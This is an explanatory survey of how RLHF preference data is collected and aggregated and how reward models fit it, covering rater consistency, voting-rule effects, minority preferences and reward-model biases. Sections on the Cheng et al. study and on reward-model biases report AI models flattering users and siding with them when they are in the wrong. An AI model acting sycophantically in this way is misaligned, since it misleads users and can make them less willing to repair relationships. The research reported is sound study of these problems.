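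Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters raised the average ratings and flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing these raters, but the analysis reports them as the gap between the two halves. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

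A reward model trained on the remaining raters would thus learn a stricter standard of harm, but it is unclear whether that standard would be better. Someone who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which may account for part of the link between consistency and severity. A developer also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting such raters improves a reward model.

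### Whether a weak preference is enough

A rater can have a real preference that a reward model could learn, even if she often contradicts herself. Suppose she chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. The Bradley-Terry model represents this as a gap of log 3, or about 1.1 points, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But if her choices are independent, two of them match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone who is guessing.

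Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply when a rater's choices vary because she gives different weight to legitimate considerations on different days. They make two exceptions. If a rater has no preference, the model has nothing to learn from her answers, however many she gives. If a rater's choices vary with the wording of the question or the order of the responses, the model may learn to reward something irrelevant. These cases can't be told apart from a single answer per rater.

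Developers can easily show the responses in random order, so that a habit of clicking on the left doesn't favour either one. Such habits may be rare. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses they compared and found no bias towards the first or second. Developers can also ask how strong a preference is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

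Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the result is unsurprising because weak preferences ought to be less stable. Dropping the weak ones has a drawback, since close comparisons can matter a great deal in training. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models on it. The models still learned most of the signal when the reversed pairs were those with the clearest differences, but hardly any when they were the closest pairs. Developers could at least collect a few repeated judgements on close pairs, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for datasets generally, to estimate how many of those labels are guesses.

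### What agreement between raters shows

Developers more often check whether different raters agree. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed on 73% of comparisons. All these figures are well above the 50% that guessing would produce. Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and the original raters, and Wu's own participants matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

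An agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. InstructGPT's 72.6% could mean that all the comparisons were moderately difficult and each rater picked the more popular response about 84% of the time. It could equally mean that raters always agreed on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the other 55%, which would make those labels uninformative. Developers can distinguish these possibilities only by collecting several judgements of each pair.

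Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia released in 2025. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Agreement reached 0.89 on weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises larger disagreements more heavily, so a two-step difference between raters counts four times as much as a one-step difference.

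The kappa of 0.89 is not comparable with InstructGPT's figure, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair they kept the three judgements that were closest together, and they discarded the pair if even those three were too far apart. Suppose five raters give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, and records a clear preference for the second response. It discards the scores of the two raters who preferred the first, one of them strongly. The kappa therefore gives little indication of how often people agree before this filtering.

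The strength of the recorded preferences also varied with the company that supplied the raters. Raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm judgments, while raters from Translated gave hedged ones more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, although Translated's raters also worked on different and possibly easier prompts. If training explains the difference, the recorded strength of a preference partly reflects how the company taught its raters to express their judgments.

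Even complete agreement would show only that raters are applying the same standard. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters are meant to reproduce the developer's judgement or identify facts. It is a poor check when they are meant to represent a population, because if the population disagrees, an accurate sample of it should too. Discarding the pairs that raters disagree on makes the data look more reliable but removes some of the disagreement they were there to report.

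Checking raters against themselves avoids this difficulty. Liu and colleagues recommend it for preference data because there is usually no true label to check against, and two careful people may reasonably disagree. But a rater who always chooses the longer response will pass. Reading behaviour may also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* reports that people who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, while those who simply reread the text were more likely to agree. The researchers interpret the switching as indecision. A developer could use it to find pairs that need a second opinion, but not to find mistakes that every rater makes confidently.

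### Errors that attentive raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for such a mistake in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They first asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of about 900 texts and another group to mark specific errors in them. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistencies, where the response misrepresented information in the request.

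Inattention does not explain this well. The researchers planted responses that belonged to a different prompt, and people rated these below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But people also marked the planted responses as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole response and let it affect their judgement of the details.

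Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by instructing the models to respond either with authority, as if very knowledgeable, or with caution, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions called for simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in the responses without seeing the instructions, and the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the truth. Crowd workers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more of them when the response was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

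The researchers were not neutral judges, because they had designed the experiment and expected tone to matter. The models are also long out of date, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. But the mechanism does not depend on a weak model, because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. Accordingly, crowd workers in the first experiment agreed least about factual errors (0.64) and most about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

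The natural response is to employ raters who know the subject and give them the means to check answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for questions about science and mathematics and professional experience for questions about software. They encouraged raters to search the internet but forbade them to use language models. Reward models trained on the data beat the best earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks. The raters' expertise may explain some of that gain, but the dataset was also four times the size of its predecessor and covered more kinds of task, and nobody repeated the work with ordinary raters for comparison. The agreement figures also do not show whether expertise helped, because agreement was almost the same among specialists as among general raters, and the researchers calculated both figures after removing disagreements.

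A rater's judgments may depend on her condition that day as well as on her knowledge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work for long periods under stress, or who have been labelling disturbing content, may start to favour different responses, such as ones that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and averaging would not cancel the shift. This is a hypothesis, and the paper sets out five predictions and a plan for testing them but reports no results yet. It also acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot responses.

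### Preferring advice that may do harm

Sycophancy is endorsing a user's view or conduct because it is the user's, regardless of its merit. People can like a sycophantic response that doesn't serve them, even when no fact is in dispute. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues first gave 11 language models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, several thousand requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

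The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and saw an AI response that either took that person's side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

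Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change their own behaviour. On the combined measure, people who had received the agreeable advice scored 28% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 25% respectively. The Decoder also reports that when participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeable advice.

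In both experiments, participants nevertheless rated the agreeable model's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Each person saw only one model, so these are differences between groups, not direct choices between the two models. The third experiment varied whether participants believed the advice came from a person or an AI, which made no difference to how much it influenced them. The Decoder reports that across all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality.

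How far this shows a preference against people's own interests depends on whether they should have apologised. In the imagined disputes, there is some reason to think they should have, because the Reddit community had already found the person at fault. In the real disputes, no outsider had heard both sides, and the model in the critical group was instructed to condemn the participant's conduct whatever it was, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also had no neutral condition, so the reported effects are differences between agreement and criticism, and the harm from sycophantic advice may be smaller when compared with no advice. All the participants were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not how their relationships fared.

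The results also apply more directly to users than to hired raters. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice about her own marriage is in the same position as the participants. A rater reading about a stranger's quarrel has no pride at stake and may notice flattery more easily, so the two kinds of feedback may deserve different weight.

Asking people a more pointed question might not help them notice sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' study, some participants who had talked to the sycophantic model described it in written comments as objective, fair and free from bias. Such comments were about as common among participants who had talked to the critical model.

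## One reward for raters who disagree

Raters who judge carefully and stand by their choices can still disagree because they want different things. When a user writes about a quarrel with his brother, one rater may always choose the blunt reply and another the gentle one. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so fitting it settles the disagreement. Developers rarely choose how it is settled, and the loss function and the data usually determine the outcome.

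*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. One example is the rater's identity, since developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. Hidden context also includes the rater's instructions, the day of the week, lapses of attention and clicks that reflect no preference. Averaging out lapses of attention makes a reward model more accurate, but when raters hold different values, developers who average their choices are deciding whose values count.

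### The voting rule inside the Bradley-Terry model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. For comparisons, a response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest. There, a small change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged, which for the Bradley-Terry loss means that every response A satisfies

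average over c of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = average over c of P(A preferred to c)

where c runs over all the responses, and A counts as tying with itself. The right side is A's actual win rate, which ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for A. It rises with r(A), and it is the same function of the score for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

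The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each response any score. The result also holds when some responses appear more often than others, as long as the Borda count gives those responses more weight and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. The third assumption matters more, because a real reward model has to score all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. Real reward models therefore follow the Borda count only approximately.

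The Borda count can differ from both majority opinion and average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from A. C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But the reward model ranks B first, because 40% of people prefer B to A and 90% prefer B to C, which gives B a Borda count of (40% + 90%) / 2 = 65%, compared with 60% for A.

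Without C in the dataset, A would have come first. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses the dataset includes. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can change the rewards of unrelated ones. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, although the developer must then decide what counts as close.

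B's victory may be reasonable. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that please some and annoy others, which may suit a general assistant answering a sensitive question. Critics usually object that it favours blandness, which would be a worse fault in fiction.

### A majority that cares little and a minority that cares a lot

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how a reward model can fail a minority, using the case of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. The company asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about financial aid for low-income students.

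Suppose 80% of users value an answer that omits the aid information at 1 and an answer that includes it at 0, while the other 20% value omitting it at 0 and including it at 10. Including the information has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for omitting it. But if every user picks the answer they value more, the answer without the information wins 80% of the comparisons. The difference d between the two fitted rewards must then satisfy σ(d) = 0.8, so the answer without the information scores ln 4, or about 1.39 points, higher. The difference would be the same if the minority valued the information at 1,000.

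Optimisation can then widen the gap. If the base policy gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 leaves the information out 94% of the time.

When choices are noisy, they partly reflect how strong each preference is. Suppose each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, so that someone who sees a difference of 1 between two answers picks the better one only 73% of the time. The minority still almost always picks the answer it prefers, and the answer without the information now wins only 58% of comparisons. That answer still comes first, but its lead shrinks to 0.34 points.

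A better algorithm cannot fully solve this, because the comparisons lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations choosing between A, which is worth 0 to everyone, and B. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so A is better on average. If people always choose the option they value more, both populations split evenly and produce identical data.

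Collecting more information from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues report recent theoretical work showing that two comparisons from each rater can reveal the mix of preferences in a population when one cannot, provided those preferences have a simple enough structure. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

Expected utility is also open to dispute as a standard. It requires putting different people's gains on a common scale, and it gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, whom Siththaranjan and colleagues warn it could be dangerous to cater to. The minority in the college case has a strong preference because of a real need, but a fanatic's preference can be just as strong.

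### The incentive to misreport

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose three raters rank three replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A's Borda count is 80% and B's is 70%. If the two raters who favour B claim to prefer C to A, A's count falls to 60% and B wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for raters with different preferences are vulnerable too. It proves that, for one such method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. Complete protection requires a method that never rewards lying, but any such method has to follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With k raters, it can therefore achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case.

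Partial protection against strategic lying is easier to achieve. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), two raters score a response 6 and a third scores it 3. The third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in a method that removes most of the incentive to lie, under restrictive assumptions about the available policies and data. Strategic lying is probably a minor problem among contractors who have no stake in the model's answers. It matters more when feedback comes from users, or from groups campaigning over a political topic.

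### Cyclic preferences

Some disagreements do not fit on a single scale at all. Suppose raters compare a brief reply, a warm reply and a thorough one, and fall into three equal groups:

- The first group prefers brief to warm, and warm to thorough.
- The second prefers warm to thorough, and thorough to brief.
- The third prefers thorough to brief, and brief to warm.

Each rater's preferences are consistent, yet two thirds of raters prefer the brief reply to the warm one, two thirds prefer the warm reply to the thorough one, and two thirds prefer the thorough reply to the brief one. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. No reward can match all three majorities, because the brief reply would have to score above the warm one, the warm one above the thorough one, and the thorough one above the brief one. Bradley-Terry fitting gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split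 on every pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward function can match all the majority preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that with at least three raters and randomly generated rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. We can infer little from this second result about how often real raters produce cycles. In the simplest case the theorem covers, every ranking is equally likely, so the wider population is evenly split on every pair and cycles arise only from which raters happen to be on the panel. A cycle among poor responses would also matter less than one among the best.

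Cycles arise in real data when the criteria conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, and had them rank language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects, though it searched every set of three measures and so had many chances to find one. Measures are not people, but a rater who cares about both accuracy and brevity faces a similar conflict.

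### Treating disagreement as noise

The standard procedure averages over disagreement, which works under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward ranks responses by expected utility if hidden context shifts people's valuations in the same random way for every response. Lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition. Averaging also makes sense when raters supply evidence about a fact. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature suggesting that votes from a varied group can answer factual questions more accurately.

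A single reward does the most harm to minorities whose disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, like the students who need financial aid. Many developers increase this harm through a step that looks like routine data cleaning. They collect several judgements of a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward to such data amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the earlier example with three responses, keeping only the majority's choice moves A ahead of B, the winner when developers keep every judgement.

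### Keeping a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version the reward model outputs a mean m and a variance v for each response, and predicts choices by

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a number into a probability much as σ does. A response that divides raters will sometimes lose to poor alternatives and sometimes beat good ones, and the model can fit this pattern by giving it a large variance. A second version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores.

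The researchers tested both on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The rater's objective is hidden context because the reward model's input doesn't include it. In the original data, however, the prompt often revealed the objective, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

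| Reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (ten scores), both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (ten scores), both, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution, near the low end of the predicted scores, instead of by the mean. Scoring by the mean made the reward model favour harmful responses more often than the standard model did. Scoring by the 1st percentile nearly halved the standard model's rate, because harmful but helpful responses had a wide spread of scores. The version with a mean and variance improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. The researchers did not train a policy against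 any of these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown. Scoring by the 1st percentile also penalises every divisive response, including a blunt reply that some users need.

The method is more clearly useful for diagnosis. Differences between responses accounted for 0.89 of the variation in the model's scores on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture. A developer could use such a drop to detect conflicting standards that nobody had recorded.

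Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that separate distributions do not record who holds which preference. Suppose two pieces of advice each please half the users. If the same half dislikes both, those users get nothing useful even when given both pieces, but if different halves dislike them, everyone gets something useful. The distributions are the same in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each meant to represent a group with consistent preferences. They accept that the objection matters little when a chatbot's responses are scored one at a time.

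A small set of reward functions can match how raters split on each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that the number of functions needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of raters. For the college chatbot, five would be enough, with four that score the answer without aid information higher and one that scores the answer with it higher. The developer must still decide how to use them. Picking one at random for each conversation would preserve the 80/20 split, but a student who needs the information would see it only one time in five.

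### Personalising the reward

If the chatbot had data on which students had low incomes, it could resolve the conflict by giving each group the answer that group prefers. Personalisation works best in cases like this, where one user's answer has no effect on anyone else. Developers cannot collect thousands of comparisons from each user, so they usually assume that people's preferences vary along a few shared dimensions and estimate each user's position on them from a handful of choices.

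Current reward models are not very good at predicting individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in all three areas: art and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to judge personalised responses, and their scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. Much larger language models acting as judges did about as well. However, trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the difficulty may be that it is hard to judge what suits somebody else.

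More accurate predictions would bring a different problem, because personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, as Halpern and colleagues warn. A reward model fitted to one user's choices would also learn that user's taste for flattery, with no other raters' choices to dilute it. Some decisions cannot be personalised, such as whether a chatbot should help someone write a threatening letter, because the recipient also has an interest in the answer.

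A developer could build separate systems for different groups instead, which requires less data about each person. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a party of diners splitting up between two restaurants. They point out that this approach may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that training on human comparisons already combines people's preferences, so developers should openly choose the rule for combining them. In one of their proposals, a panel of raters ranks the responses to each prompt, a stated voting rule merges the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model predicts how each kind of person would rate a response, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the public. This approach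 is most attractive for contested policy questions, where people may accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair say in it.

The main cost is that somebody has to choose the rule, and the choice can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
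| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins under instant runoff, because C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities also form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A third rule, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options only by how voters compare those two, unless it lets a single voter decide everything. Panels also reduce the number of prompts that can be labeled. With five people answering each prompt, the same budget covers only a fifth as many.

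Another option is a rule that selects a mixture of responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without scoring each one separately. Two policies then compete to produce the preferred response, until neither can improve its chances by changing. In the cycle of brief, warm and thorough replies, the resulting policy gives each reply a third of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, the policy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others by majority vote.

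Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare Nash learning with standard RLHF by how far average utility can fall below the best achievable level. They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a user prefers A to B with probability σ(s · (u(A) − u(B))), where a larger s means more reliable choices. For large s, standard RLHF can fall short by a factor of at least about s, and if the policy must stay close to the base policy, by a factor that grows exponentially with s. Nash learning falls short by a factor of at most about s/2, with or without that constraint. No method can guarantee better if each user supplies only one comparison.

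The college chatbot can still fail even with the best possible guarantee. If its users choose noisily, as in the second version of the example, their utilities fit this model with s = 10. A 58% majority still prefers the answer without aid information, so Nash learning with no KL penalty would always give that answer. Average utility would be 0.8 when 2 was possible. This shortfall, a factor of 2.5, is within the factor of about 5 that the guarantee allows.

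## How reward models go wrong

Even after a developer has decided whose preferences count, the reward model may predict those preferences badly. Suppose it scores long answers about back pain too highly. This error could have four causes, and simply collecting more comparisons reliably fixes only one of them.

### Four sources of error

A reward model's error may be due to chance. If only a few dozen comparisons pair a long answer with a short one, the long answers may have won more often than they usually would, through luck or a few careless clicks. More comparisons reduce this kind of error. If raters choose one answer over another 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1 point, the fitted gap will typically be off by about 0.2 points after 100 comparisons and by about 0.02 after 10,000. Careless clicks also shrink every gap, even with more data, but the answers stay in the right order.

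Raters may favour long answers, perhaps because they skim and mistake length for thoroughness. A reward model that learns this preference is predicting its raters correctly, but it is also copying their error. Training it on more comparisons from the same raters makes it copy that error more accurately.

Alternatively, the raters may have read every word and picked the better answer each time, but the better answers happened to be longer. Length then predicts their choices, and a reward model may learn to rely on it because length is easier to detect than sound medical advice. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut. More data of the same kind doesn't correct it, because the better answers are still longer. It helps to add examples in which length and quality don't match, such as long, empty answers that raters turned down.

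Finally, the policy may start writing 2,000-word answers when the reward model was trained on none longer than 500 words. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and its training data doesn't determine how it should. Collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers would help more than collecting further comparisons of short ones, which would not address the problem.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a sense of how much accuracy a reward model loses when it extrapolates. They labeled all the training pairs with an existing reward model, which served as the gold reward, meaning the score that stands for the true objective. A reward model trained on responses from a public dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy had written. Extrapolation explains only part of this drop. Even a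 reward model trained on the policy's own responses ranked only 66.0% of such pairs correctly, perhaps because one model's responses to a prompt resemble each other. The gap of about 7 points between the two reward models on the policy's pairs is a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to extrapolation.

Preference data also cannot easily supply an ability that the underlying language model lacks. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models and found that, for mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the choice of preference data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematical answers better than ones built on Llama models ten times the size.

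### What comparisons leave open

Even unlimited data from perfect raters would not determine a unique reward function. Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, because the constant cancels out of the formulas for both.

This freedom can mislead anyone who compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every answer about tax law and none to answers about cats. Answers about tax law tend to be longer, so the scores will correlate with length, even if length has no effect on which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

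Training depends on the size of the gaps between scores on the same prompt, which a ranking does not determine. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give any of three answers. One reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1.9 and 0. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the first reward model gives the best answer 87% of the time and the middle one 12%. Under the second, the figures are 54% and 45%. A test that counts correctly ordered pairs would give both reward models a perfect score. Best-of-n sampling would also pick the same answer with either one, because it uses only the order.

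Comparisons contain some information about how much better one answer is than another, but only where choices vary. If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards widens, so the final gap depends on when training stops and on what the reward model has learned from other pairs. Even where choices vary, the estimated gap depends on the function used to convert gaps into preference rates. A 99% preference implies a gap 4.6 times as wide as a 73% preference does under the logistic function, but 3.8 times as wide under the cumulative normal distribution. Choices between two answers cannot show which function is right, because either can reproduce any percentage.

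### Testing one feature at a time

Longer answers may win because of their length or because of other features that happen to accompany length in the data, and counting wins cannot distinguish the two. The direct test is to change only one feature of an answer and see whether people and reward models react the same way.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test for five features common in AI-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o made each counterfactual pair by rewriting an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewriting the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. In a pair testing jargon, for example, one answer about the benefits of exercise might mention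 healthy blood pressure and the other "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict. The four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, were all trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vague version in about 61%. On both jargon and vagueness, they contradicted the human majority in more than half of pairs. For jargon, this is slightly worse than chance, because a model that picked the jargon at random in 47.5% of pairs would have contradicted the majority about 49% of the time.

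List formatting gave a very different result. The reward models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models seem to have learned a real human preference, though developers may not want to encourage it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 examples of the training data. When only one of two responses was a list, the list had won 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model based on this feature alone would give lists an extra 0.64 points. Jargon had won 54.4% of the time, which is worth 0.18 points. It had a slight advantage in ordinary data, perhaps because people who know a subject use its vocabulary, but people usually rejected it when it was the main difference between two answers. Jargon therefore looks like a shortcut. The researchers raise another possibility, that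 raters notice jargon more when little else varies.

For sycophancy, people split about evenly between the agreeable version and the neutral one. The reward models chose the agreeable version only slightly less often overall, yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the same answers, they preferred the agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time.

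Some of these disagreements reflect uncertainty among the human judges. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people guessing between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they sometimes called a tie, as these judges could. A reward model that contradicts the majority on one of these pairs has therefore not clearly made a mistake. The judges' overall preference for shorter answers is harder to explain by guessing. Judges agreed much more about vagueness, but those judges were the researchers themselves, who used questions about scientific research and considered a preference for vague answers to them a clear flaw. The four reward models were also all trained on the same Skywork data, so the habits they share may not be typical of reward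 models in general.

### Biases that persist in strong reward models

Testing reward models on questions with known answers avoids the problem of uncertain judges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with a 2023 reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones, including the leader on a major benchmark. These tests measure errors against the correct answer rather than the raters' judgments, so a bad result could come from the reward model's own error or from a habit it learned accurately from its raters.

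For the length test, the researchers collected three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. Padding the correct solution should not change how often a reward model prefers it to the incorrect one. To test for bias against uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often it beat a wrong answer stated plainly. For sycophancy, they chose questions that the reward model otherwise got right, added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the reward model then scored the wrong answer higher.

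| Reward model | Prefers short correct solution to wrong one | Prefers padded correct solution to wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
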